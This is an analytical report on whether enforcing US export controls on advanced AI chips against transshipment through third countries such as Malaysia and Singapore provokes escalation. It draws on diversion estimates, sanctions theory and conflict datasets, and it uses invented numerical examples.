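# Does enforcing chip export controls against transshipment through third countries provoke escalation?

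## Chip controls, transit countries and what counts as escalation

Export controls are laws that require a seller to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The United States has long applied them to weapons and to goods with both civil and military uses. Since October 2022 it has also applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), to keep those chips out of China. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

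Some controlled chips still reach China through other countries, which brings a third government into a dispute between two. The sender state, here the United States, imposes the control. The target state is the one the sender wants to keep the goods from, such as China, or Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A transit state is a country in between, such as Malaysia or Singapore. Transshipment means sending goods through a transit state on the way to somewhere else. It is an ordinary part of trade and is lawful unless it breaks a control. Diversion is a narrower term for delivering controlled goods to a user or country for which nobody had a licence.

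To stop diversion, the United States has to act against people in countries with which it has no dispute. This might slow the flow of chips, but it might also give China a new reason to retaliate and the transit country a first reason to object. Either reaction could lead to a further American response.

### What the American rules forbid

The October 2022 rule required a licence for sending China advanced chips, computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) restated its purpose as restricting exports that would help China modernise its military and its surveillance. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls also cover many chips that factories outside the United States make with American technology. This is why BIS claims authority over such a chip even when it goes from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse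 in Malaysia without entering the United States.

Under the 2022 rule, whether a seller needed a licence depended mostly on the chips' destination, so Chinese companies had considerable room to buy them for their subsidiaries abroad. BIS closed that gap in October 2023. From 17 November of that year, a seller needed a licence to supply a company anywhere in the world if the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. (BIS calls the embargoed group, which includes China and Russia, Country Group D:5.) BIS would presume against granting those licences. The same rule extended the licence requirement to a longer list of countries, with a presumption of approval for buyers that had no such parent. Malaysia and Singapore were not on the list. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy the chips without a licence, while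 a Chinese-owned one there needed a licence that it would almost certainly not get.

In January 2025 BIS published the much broader Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set up a worldwide licence system for advanced chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not apply the framework. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the agency's later statement that the framework "has never been enforced". The law firm Crowell & Moring explains that the framework had moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into a new part of the regulations, so when BIS dropped it, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement had gone too. On 31 May 2026 BIS clarified that the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States.

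By then the United States had loosened its controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The limits are 21,000 points of "total processing performance", a measure of raw computing power, and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The seller must show that no American customer will wait longer as a result, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

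This relaxation covers only direct exports from the United States. BIS still presumes refusal for re-exports of the same H200 from Malaysia to China, and for sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Since January 2026, a firm in Shanghai has therefore had a better legal chance of getting an H200 than its own branch in Kuala Lumpur. Because the rules for China and for third countries now differ, a Chinese complaint about one need not be a complaint about the other.

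### Shipping chips and renting them

All of these rules concern shipped hardware. A company can also use chips through remote access, by renting time on a machine in somebody else's data centre and sending its work over the internet. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes older BIS advice that the export rules did not cover this service because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies that could not import the chips could therefore rent them in Southeast Asia, as *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, points out, and in most cases they broke no American rule. The Remote Access Rule of November 2026 now restricts the practice.

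News stories often cover physical diversion and remote access together. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* relays an investigation by the news site The Information, which alleged that one network had moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. The investigation also described the sale of computing time in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

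Diverting a server and renting out computing time differ legally, and the difference bears on escalation. Anyone who diverts a server breaks an existing rule, so a government that stops the shipment is enforcing that rule. Renting out computing time was a legal business for a Malaysian data centre, so a ban takes away income that had been lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as a way to keep companies from getting round existing restrictions, while WilmerHale calls it a significant shift in policy. WilmerHale's reading seems better given BIS's earlier advice, and if it is right, a hostile response to the rule would be partly a response to a new control.

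### How much gets through

Nobody can count diverted chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from indirect evidence such as customs records. The exporting and importing countries both record the same trade, and their figures should roughly agree. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Isabel Juniewicz applied this check for the research organisation Epoch AI to servers, the rack-mounted computers that hold AI chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, about $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of exports Malaysia recorded.

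The check assumes that smugglers have to deceive customs officers when the chips leave Malaysia but have much less need to when they enter China, because, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes, selling the chips there is not illegal. Diverted servers would then appear in the Chinese figures but not the Malaysian ones, which is the pattern in the data.

Other things can produce the same pattern. Import figures usually include freight and insurance while export figures usually do not, but that explains a difference of only a few per cent, and China's figure is six times Malaysia's. A more serious possibility is that the two customs services credit the trade to different countries. Importing countries commonly record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the shipment is going next. If a Malaysian factory assembles a server and sells it through Hong Kong, China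 may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, even if nobody is hiding anything. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may also be missing from Malaysia's export figures.

Plenty of servers contain no controlled chip, so a count of servers does not show how many controlled chips were shipped. The Taiwanese trade figures in Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* have a broader version of this problem, because their published categories put cheap notebooks and very expensive AI machines under one heading. Average prices would help tell the two kinds of server apart. The Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips in October 2026, worth about $12.2 million, or some $400,000 each. If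 the servers in China's import records cost anything like that, ordinary office machines cannot explain the gap. The $3.2 billion is not a maximum either, because the method misses goods that importers misdescribe in China too.

Epoch AI has also estimated the total for all routes, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) instead of dollars. It used two methods. The first started from cases that indictments and press investigations had described in 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and raised it because much smuggling never comes to light (its middle guess is that a quarter does). This gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and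 gave a median of about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes remote access.

The interval is wide because both the starting figure and the detection rate are uncertain. About nine tenths of the starting figure comes from two unproven cases: an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres appear to hold. The detection rate rests partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured it for chips.

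Still, the two estimates are compatible. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case into about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate the Malaysian gap, if all of it were diverted chips, would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of the median total. Far less diversion has been documented shipment by shipment. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, and said that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Diversion is therefore probably large enough that stopping it would noticeably hurt China, but its scale is uncertain enough that Washington and a transit government could disagree in good faith about how bad it is.

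### The tools of enforcement

The American tools differ mainly in whom they penalize. Prosecution penalizes particular people and companies. Outlook India reports that in October 2026 American prosecutors charged the owner of a computer supplier with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The charges remain unproven. Prosecutors need evidence that will stand up in court and a defendant whom American marshals can reach, and many of the people involved live outside the United States.

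The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List, which names foreign firms and other organisations to which exports require a licence that BIS usually refuses. BIS can add a trading company in Kuala Lumpur without a trial. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025 and suspended that November, extended these restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed entities.

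A country-wide licence requirement goes much further because it burdens honest buyers as well as dishonest ones. The Remote Access Rule imposed one on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempted companies headquartered in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Washington can also press the transit government to do the policing itself. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for such chips later that year. The United States may back such a request with a secondary measure, which is a penalty on a third country's firms or government for dealing with the target state. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department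 will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. The categories overlap a little, since a BIS listing of a Malaysian firm for supplying China is itself a secondary measure.

### The response scale

Judging whether a dispute has escalated requires a ranking of the actions governments take against each other. The response scale has six steps, and every example in the table is invented.

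| Step | Response | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | BIS lists a Malaysian freight company, and neither Beijing nor Kuala Lumpur reacts |
| 1 | Protest | China's foreign ministry summons the American ambassador over a smuggling trial |
| 2 | Action against named firms | China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs the country's own export controls, forbids Chinese suppliers to sell to two American chip designers |
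| 3 | Broad trade measure | Malaysia puts an export tax on all electronic components bound for the United States |
| 4 | Coercion of people or seizure of property | Chinese police bar an American executive from leaving the country until Washington drops a case |
| 5 | Military action | A Chinese warship stops a freighter that is carrying confiscated servers back to California |

Escalation is a response by any of the three governments that ranks above the last step in the dispute. If BIS lists five Chinese firms and MOFCOM lists five American ones, both moves are at step 2, so MOFCOM has retaliated without escalating. If MOFCOM instead restricts exports of a metal to every American buyer, China has escalated to step 3. If Washington then puts a tariff on Chinese goods, it has matched China at step 3.

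The scale is a ranking and has no units. A trade measure on a minor product may hurt less than action against one very large company, although it ranks higher. An arrest for smuggling that leads to an ordinary trial belongs at step 2, with action against named firms, while an arrest meant to extract a concession belongs at step 4. The two can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, since governments seldom admit to using arrests to extract concessions.

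China, the transit state and the sender state can each escalate. A transit state that has tolerated the prosecution of a few traders might respond to a country-wide licence requirement with a trade measure of its own. The sender state can also escalate without provocation from the other two because its milder tools have failed. When Washington moves from listing firms to requiring licences for whole countries, it goes from step 2 to step 3, because a country-wide licence requirement is a broad trade measure.

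### What enforcement adds

China objects to the chip controls themselves, and would presumably do so even if no transit state were involved. Retaliation after an enforcement action is therefore weak evidence that enforcement provoked it, unless we know how China would have responded to the controls alone. If BIS lowered the performance limit for chips sold to China and listed ten firms in Singapore on the same day, and China restricted exports of a mineral a week later, the timing would not show which action China was responding to.

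Cases in which only one of the two changed can separate the effects of controls on China from those of third-country restrictions. The October 2023 rule is a poor case because BIS redrew the control and widened its geography in the same document. The January 2026 rule is better because it eased sales to China but left the third-country restrictions unchanged. The guidance of 31 May 2026 is better still for the opposite case, because it reaffirmed an old requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad and added no new limit on China itself.

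Even in clean cases, it can be hard to tell whether a state is retaliating against enforcement or against the original control. A control that leaks does the target state little harm, so the target has little reason to take on the burdens of retaliating. When enforcement closes the leak, the target feels the full effect of the original control, perhaps years after the sender announced it. If China then retaliates, enforcement has triggered the retaliation, but the grievance may still be the control. A transit state's response is easier to interpret because that state was never the object of the control. Whatever it does in reply to a licence requirement or a threatened penalty is a response to enforcement.

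## What theory predicts when a transit route is closed

Before anyone can react to the closing of a transit route, the state imposing the controls must decide to close it, and such states often hold back. *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon 2015) uses game theory to examine when a government will enforce sanctions against its own firms. Enforcement reduces those firms' sales, and foreign competitors may pick up the business, so a government may not enforce its sanctions even if it sincerely wants them to work. But if it is lenient, the firms learn that they can ignore the law, and the sanctions fail.

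The same dilemma applies to chips. An American company that sells servers to a dealer in Kuala Lumpur earns the same money whether the servers stay there or go on to Shenzhen. If other customers are waiting for the chips, the company loses little when the dealer's orders stop. It loses more if supply has caught up with demand, or if the Chinese buyers switch permanently to a domestic rival such as Huawei. On this reasoning, American enforcement should be strictest while chips are scarce and Chinese substitutes are poor.

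Bapat and Kwon's model concerns a government and its own firms. The dealer in Kuala Lumpur is foreign, so Washington can reach him only by blacklisting him or pressing the Malaysian government. Either step uses up goodwill, which the model leaves out. A sender therefore has more reason to tolerate diversion through a transit state than to tolerate illegal sales by a company at home.

### When retaliation pays

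Suppose the state imposing the controls closes the route, and the target state loses 5 units of whatever its government cares about. The numbers here are invented. The target can retaliate, for example by halting exports of a mineral, but it then loses 3 units in sales whether or not the retaliation works. If the first state gives in and reopens the route, the target gets its 5 units back. If the chance of that is *p*, the target gains 5*p* units on average from retaliating and loses 3, so retaliation is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 3/5, or 0.6.

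The threshold is what the target loses by retaliating divided by the loss that retaliation might undo. If a whole control makes the target lose 40 units, the threshold is 3/40, or 0.075, so even a small chance of success is enough to justify retaliating. The threshold also falls when the target loses less by retaliating. If foreign buyers cannot do without the mineral and the target loses only 1 unit by withholding it, the threshold for retaliating against the route's closure falls to 0.2.

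This suggests, but does not prove, that a target will tolerate a route closure more readily than a new control. A sender will usually reopen one route more readily than abandon a whole policy, so *p* may be higher for the route. The 5 units may also be too high. If smugglers can move their business from Malaysia to Vietnam within a month, the target loses a month of deliveries and pays some extra commission, which is much less than the value of the trade.

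The same closure can also lead to retaliation or no response depending on what the target's leaders expect to happen next. If they think the sender will answer retaliation with a measure that costs the target another 2 units, retaliation costs 5 in all, and even certain success would only break even. If they think accepting the closure would lead to two more of the same size, and successful retaliation would prevent them, 15 units are at stake and the threshold probability of success is again 0.2.

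### Who gives way

The political scientist Daniel Drezner built a theory of sanctions around those beliefs. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) defines economic coercion as a threat or act that disrupts trade with another state unless that state meets a stated political demand. In his theory, each side considers how much a deadlock would hurt it and how a concession would affect their next dispute. In a deadlock, the sender carries out its threat and the target still refuses. Conceding gives the other side an advantage and the target a reputation for weakness. Both effects matter more between adversaries than between allies, because adversaries expect frequent disputes.

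The paradox is that a sender is keener to coerce an adversary, since it minds a deadlock less when a rival suffers from it, but an adversary has the most reason to refuse. Drezner predicts significant concessions when the two states expect little conflict and a deadlock would hurt the target far more than the sender. If they expect little conflict but the difference in harm is small, the sender does not try coercion. If they expect frequent conflict, a large difference leads to moderate concessions and a small one to minor concessions.

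Drezner opens with two contrasting cases. United Nations sanctions after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990 cost Iraq roughly half its pre-war national product, but Iraq gave up no territory until a coalition drove it out by force. The United States only withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a close partner, and in 1992 a new Israeli government agreed to freeze new settlement building.

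The American chip controls do not quite fit Drezner's definition, because Washington has made no clear demand that China could meet to end them. American pressure on transit states fits much better. Washington wants those governments to police their ports, they have few serious quarrels with it, and losing American chips would hurt them far more than it would hurt the United States. Drezner's theory would therefore predict significant concessions from Malaysia and Singapore, perhaps before Washington imposes any penalty.

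China's retaliation also fits the theory, with the roles reversed. China now demands that Washington withdraw a measure, and the United States decides whether to concede. Because the two are adversaries, the theory predicts that China will accept considerable costs to apply pressure and that the United States will concede little. In the terms of the example, *p* is low, but China may still retaliate because its reputation is at stake as well as the route.

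Two features of the theory limit what it can predict about escalation. First, the target in Drezner's game can concede or stand firm but cannot retaliate, so standing firm could mean anything from silence to a trade embargo on the response scale. Second, *A model of economic coercion*, the chapter that sets out the game, uses alliances as the practical measure of how much conflict two states expect. Malaysia and Singapore are not formally allied with either the United States or China, so this measure does not show which of the two they would rather disappoint.

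Repeated pressure may also win fewer concessions. Drezner tested the theory on Russia's pressure on its former Soviet neighbours in the 1990s, and Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, did the same for the following decade. The later study found that Russia's sanctions had become considerably less effective and the theory's predictions less accurate. Hillebrand and Bervoets tentatively suggest that Russia's early successes led its neighbours to find other trading partners and energy sources. A transit government that gives way to Washington over chips today would likewise have a reason to buy some of its future chips elsewhere.

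### The transit state's choice

In the same invented example, the transit state gains 2 units from the trade, through port business, fees and investment in data centres. If it lets the trade continue, the sender may restrict the transit state's own supply of chips, and it would then lose 10 units. It therefore cooperates when it thinks the chance of that loss is above 2/10, or 0.2.

If the target threatens a further loss of 5 units for cooperating, the transit state loses 7 units when it cooperates instead of 2, and the threshold rises to 0.7. This assumes that the transit state is sure the target would act. If it sees only a 50% chance of that, its expected loss from cooperating is 4.5 units and the threshold is 0.45. A Chinese threat half the size of the American one can keep a route open if the transit government doubts that Washington would carry out its threat.

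A threat of this kind would be easy to miss in a history of American–Chinese relations, because it need not affect any American company. A Chinese limit on fruit or palm oil from Malaysia would still be a broad trade measure, at step 3 of the response scale. If China imposed one in reply to Malaysia's arrest of a few smugglers, that would be an escalation against the transit state.

The transit state can also avoid the choice by passing a rule and enforcing it lightly. It then keeps most of its 2 units and makes the loss of 10 less likely. Drezner (2000) found that sanctions by groups of countries tend to break down in much this way. His results pointed to problems in enforcing agreements rather than in reaching them. Private traders evaded the sanctions, and governments went back on their commitments. If the same is true of chips, a transit government's promise to police its ports is weak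 evidence that the route will close.

### Firmness and fear

These calculations assume that each government understands what the other is doing. Robert Jervis questioned that assumption in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which contrasts two accounts of how conflicts grow. In the deterrence account, an aggressive state tests its opponent with small violations and, if they go unanswered, concludes that the opponent lacks resolve and demands more, so firmness keeps the peace. In the spiral account, both states mainly want security, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility and responds with precautions of its own, so firmness makes things worse and reassurance helps.

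Deterrence theory and the spiral model predict opposite effects from closing a transit route. If deterrence theory fits better, tolerating a smuggling route shows Beijing that American rules are negotiable, and closing it should reduce later challenges. If the spiral model fits better, Beijing will see the closure as another step in a plan to hold China back and respond by restricting exports of a mineral, which Washington will take as proof that China was hostile all along.

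Chinese retaliation alone cannot settle which account is right. Deterrence theorists would attribute it to Washington having been lax for too long, and spiral theorists to Washington having pushed too hard. For Jervis, the choice between the accounts depends on the other side's intentions, which outsiders find hardest to observe, since firmness suits an expansionist opponent and reassurance suits a frightened one. Concessions offer a somewhat better test than punishments, because they should invite further demands under the deterrence account and calm things down under the spiral account. Beijing's conduct after January 2026 is therefore worth examining, because Washington then eased restrictions on direct H200 sales while keeping its limits on third countries.

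Enforcement seems especially prone to the misreading Jervis described. Officials in the sender state tend to think that closing a loophole adds no new restriction, since the goods were never supposed to get through, but the target's companies had been receiving those goods and experience a new loss. Each government can then sincerely believe that the other moved first. The danger should be smaller when the sender prosecutes a smuggler for forging documents than when it restricts a lawful business such as remote access.

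### Chips, Taiwan and the fear of losing trade

The theories so far leave open whether a trade dispute could lead to war. Dale Copeland addressed this question in a 1996 article and a 2015 book, both called *Economic Interdependence and War*. Liberal writers had long argued that trade discourages war because war destroys the profits from trade, while realists replied that dependence on foreigners makes a state vulnerable and so more willing to fight. Copeland argued that either can happen, depending on whether leaders expect the trade to continue.

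In another invented example, trade is worth 20 units to a dependent state if it continues. If the supplier stops it, the state loses 30, because it has built industries around the imports. A war would lose it 15. When its leaders put the chance of continued trade at *q*, peace is worth 20*q* − 30(1 − *q*), or 50*q* − 30. At *q* = 0.8 that comes to 10 units, so peace is clearly better. At *q* = 0.3 it comes to −15, the same as war, and at any lower *q* war looks better. The volume of trade is the same in both cases. The usual historical example is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after an American embargo had stopped its oil.

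Copeland (2022) returned to the subject in *When Trade Leads to War* after China's military threats over Taiwan that August, asking why Russia and China were making such threats although both relied on trade. The theory bears on chip controls because Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. If the United States keeps those chips from China, China might in principle get them by seizing the factories.

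Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, accept Copeland's starting point but doubt that conquest would solve China's problem. A captured oilfield still produces oil, but TSMC's factories depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, optics from Germany, mostly American design software and specialty chemicals from Japan. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. An invader who lost those supplies could not make advanced chips in the captured factories, so leaders who feared for their chip supply would gain nothing by fighting for it.

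In *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, a paper for the think tank Defense Priorities, McCallion (2022) took the same view of chips as a prize, but also doubted that they protect Taiwan. McCallion argued that Beijing might accept enormous economic costs if it thought it was about to lose its chance of unification. In that case, chips would neither cause a war over Taiwan nor prevent one.

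Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air Force's Air War College, thinks that calling Taiwan's chip factories useless to China comes close to inviting China to seize them. His *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024) predicts that Chinese engineers would probably find a good enough way to run captured machines in time, as they already have with an older generation of lithography equipment. He also cites Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist who called in 2022 for seizing TSMC to protect China's industrial security. One economist's opinion is not government policy, as McKinney more or less admits, but it does show that the idea circulates in China. McKinney would rather have Taiwan threaten credibly to disable its own machines, and he worries that a remote switch would fail if China first cut Taiwan's fifteen internet cables.

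McKinney agrees with Pham and Scholten about the effect of export controls. A war over Taiwan would deprive China of Taiwanese chips, and fear of that loss is a reason for restraint. The more chips China has already lost to peacetime controls, the less it has left to lose. McKinney adds that if China's attempts at substitution fail, its leaders may decide that taking Taiwan's industry is the only way to catch up. Successful substitution would also weaken the reason for restraint, because China would depend less on Taiwanese chips.

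Copeland's theory doesn't require such a gloomy conclusion. In the invented example, a state that learns to make its own chips might lose 10 units instead of 30 when the supplier stops selling. Peace is then worth at least −10, which is better than war at −15 however pessimistic its leaders are. Self-sufficiency removes the motive to fight for chips, but it also reduces what the state would lose by fighting for other reasons. Which effect is larger depends on how much chips matter to Beijing's thinking about Taiwan, and McCallion would say they don't matter very much.

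Research on another conflict gives some quantitative support to the gloomier view. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) combines a model of trade with a model of diplomacy and war, and applies it to Russia and Ukraine. It finds that Ukraine's economic separation from Russia after 2014 reduced what Ukraine stood to lose in a war but made war more likely. These probabilities come from the model, though, and cannot be checked against what would have happened had the trade continued.

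Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, instead raises the possibility that if the United States and its allies restricted more chipmaking equipment and design tools, China might depend on imported chips for longer, which could itself deter it. He recognises that the costs could be significant. Pham and Scholten think that broad and inconsistent controls mostly speed up China's search for substitutes, but concede that their argument assumes the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over the coming years. The case for tight controls is stronger if war is more likely soon, before China can replace Western machines.

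McKinney and Pham and Scholten write about controls on China, so their argument needs some adjusting before it applies to a route through Malaysia. Copeland's theory emphasizes the supply that Chinese leaders expect to have in future, and a smuggling route is hard to rely on. If Washington closes the route while it licenses H200 sales to China, Chinese buyers lose that source but keep a lawful one. If it closes the route and then stops licensing too, expected access falls sharply. The theory therefore makes the second policy much more worrying, even if enforcement in Malaysia is identical.

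Much more would also have to happen for a closed route to lead to war. McKinney and Harris (2024) consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan likely within ten years, a more alarming forecast than many specialists would give. They trace the danger to developments inside China, changes in Taiwanese politics and worsening relations between Beijing and Washington. Enforcement against smugglers could worsen those relations somewhat, but it has little bearing on the other two causes.

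### The leak as a safety valve

The target may tolerate a control partly because some goods still get through. In the first invented example, a control would cost the target 40 units if nothing got through, but smuggling gives back 35. The target therefore loses 5, and if retaliating costs 3, it needs a 0.6 chance of success before it will do so. If the sender stops all the smuggling, the loss rises to 40 and the threshold drops to 0.075.

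A leak can suit everyone involved. The sender's government can claim a tough policy while its firms keep some of their sales, traders in the transit state profit, and the target gets its goods. Drezner describes a related idea in the older literature, that sanctions are a "steam valve" for pressure at home. Voters want their government to do something, so it imposes sanctions without caring much whether they work. A government with that motive has no reason to spend effort or goodwill on closing routes.

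Direct evidence for the safety valve is thin. The nearest theoretical support is Krustev's *Bargaining and Economic Coercion*, which argues that sanctions look ineffective partly because the threat of military force keeps senders from using them fully. That would give a sender a reason to leave gaps on purpose. The Cold War offers a suggestive parallel. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, the Western arrangement for keeping advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, finds that the controls did not stop Moscow from getting key technologies, and it calls the present controls on China similarly porous. But controls can leak for decades simply because they are hard to enforce, and the study blames CoCom's weak enforcement on an ever-growing list of controlled goods. Soviet restraint, if that is the right word, had many other causes.

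There are also good reasons to doubt that leaks prevent escalation for long. When smuggling becomes a scandal in the sender state, officials may respond by requiring licences for exports to a whole country, in which case the leak has delayed the escalation and made it larger. A supply that could stop at any time may not reassure the target either. Chinese leaders who expect Washington to close the routes eventually will pay for domestic substitutes now. Some Chinese companies may even welcome the closure. Drezner notes that an embargo tends to strengthen the industries that replace imports, which would include Chinese chipmakers whose customers can no longer smuggle in Nvidia's products.

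The size of the leak matters too. Epoch AI's median estimate was that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is far less than the 35 units out of 40 in the example, so closing the routes would make the controls noticeably more painful without making them a different kind of measure. A sender that wanted to relieve pressure could also do so lawfully. Licensed H200 sales relieve some of the pressure on China without teaching traders that the rules are optional.

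### Which cases reach the record

Governments choose where to enforce and can avoid states they expect to retaliate. This selection problem makes it risky to judge enforcement by its results. Suppose that six of ten transit states would accept pressure quietly and four would retaliate. If the enforcing government guesses correctly and presses only the six, the record will contain six actions and no retaliation. An observer might conclude that enforcement is safe, although it would provoke retaliation in the other four.

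Successful threats also disappear from the record. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, points out that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede before they begin. Most successes should therefore come at the threat stage, and the sanctions that governments actually impose are disproportionately those that were going to meet resistance. A transit state that quietly tightens its customs checks after a phone call from Washington may never appear in a list of enforcement actions, while one that refuses and is penalized will. Studying only the penalties would make transit states look more defiant than they are.

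These two kinds of selection push the evidence in opposite directions, and there is no general way to tell which is stronger. Senders also may not choose well. Krustev, who studied 888 sanctions cases between 1971 and 2000, argues that senders often find it rational to demand too much and so end up in difficult disputes. Most of those sanctions, however, concerned issues very different from chip smuggling. Researchers add another bias when they choose famous cases, which, according to Drezner, mostly involve adversaries and mostly failed.

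The most useful cases are those in which officials did not choose the timing. Prosecutors may unseal an indictment because police have just caught a defendant at an airport, or a newspaper can expose a smuggling network and force a government to act against a country it would have preferred to leave alone. China's response to such an action is better evidence about enforcement than its response to a rule whose timing Washington planned, since Washington may have picked a week when Beijing seemed calm.

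## Statistical studies of sanctions, evasion and conflict

Political scientists have tested some of these predictions on large datasets of past disputes. Their studies show whether armed clashes, evasion or retaliation tend to follow sanctions across many countries, which no single case can show. But most of the studies treat a sanction as one event and contain little about what happens when a government starts enforcing an existing measure against a third country.

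### How researchers count sanctions

The largest dataset relevant to the question is Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES). *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a version with 1,412 cases. Their team searched news archives for words such as "embargo" and "export controls", wrote a summary of each promising case and had coders turn the summaries into variables. In TIES, a sanction is an action by one or more countries to limit or end economic relations with a single target in order to change the target's policies.

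A threat can be an official's remark, a draft law or an existing law that would penalize certain behaviour. A case begins with the threat, or with the sanction itself if there was no threat. It ends when the target satisfies the sender, or when the sender lifts the sanction or drops the threat. If a threat disappears from the news, the coders close the case one year after its last mention. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of the cases and only threatened them in the other 567.

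TIES records who implemented a sanction and roughly what it cost each side. It has no variables for how strictly the sender enforced the measure, how many goods got through anyway, or whether the target retaliated. To find retaliation, a researcher has to look for a second case in which the roles of sender and target are reversed.

Each TIES case has only one target. If Washington threatened Malaysia with penalties over chips bound for China, the threat would be a new case with Malaysia as the target, and no variable would link it to the American dispute with China. Similarly, between 2000 and 2005 the United States pressed members of the International Criminal Court, one by one, to exempt Americans from prosecution, and TIES lists that campaign as 71 separate cases.

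It is also unclear whether the chip controls would count as a sanction. TIES lists "deny strategic materials" among the issues in dispute, which suggests that they would. But the controls come with no clear demand, so they fit neither the TIES definition nor Drezner's definition of economic coercion well.

An older dataset by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott concentrates on prominent cases, and its average sanction lasts 6.4 years, compared with 2.4 in TIES. The University of Konstanz's *EUSANCT* covers 325 threats and sanctions by the European Union, the United States and the United Nations. One version has an entry for each country in each year from 1989 to 2015, including years without threats or sanctions. Without those years, researchers could not tell whether sanctions make an outcome more likely.

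### What counts as an armed dispute

Studies of sanctions and war usually measure conflict using militarised interstate disputes (MIDs). The Correlates of War project, which compiles records of conflict since 1816, defines a MID as a case in which one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force against another. It grades each dispute by its most hostile act, from a verbal threat up to war.

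The category is broad enough that a MID can arise when a coast guard seizes a foreign fishing boat, or when a government masses troops on a border and then withdraws them. On this reference's response scale, most MIDs would belong at step 5, military action, but some boat seizures would fit better at step 4. A finding that sanctions raise the risk of MIDs is therefore much weaker than a finding that they raise the risk of war.

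Researchers study the link between sanctions and conflict by matching records of each. For example, Petrescu (2007, *Rethinking Economic Sanction Success*) combined the Correlates of War data on disputes with Hufbauer's data on sanctions to examine how sanctioning a country in a dispute affects later disputes, including those of similar countries.

### Do sanctions lead to force?

Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, asked whether sanctions replace military force or lead to it. They treat sanctions as signals. A sanction that harms the sender's own economy can show the target that the sender is serious, and the target may give way before anyone uses force. Democratic leaders find it hard to send this signal because they face domestic pressure to choose sanctions that do little harm to their own country. They also lose support at home if they back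 down, so imposing a sanction commits them. The target may then doubt that the leader is serious and stand firm, even though the leader can no longer retreat.

The results fit that account. Lektzian and Sprecher found that military force was significantly more likely after a sanction, and that democracies were highly likely to be in a militarised dispute after imposing one. "Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the increase was large. If two countries had a 0.5% chance of a dispute in any year (an invented figure) and sanctions doubled it, they would still have no dispute in 99 years out of 100.

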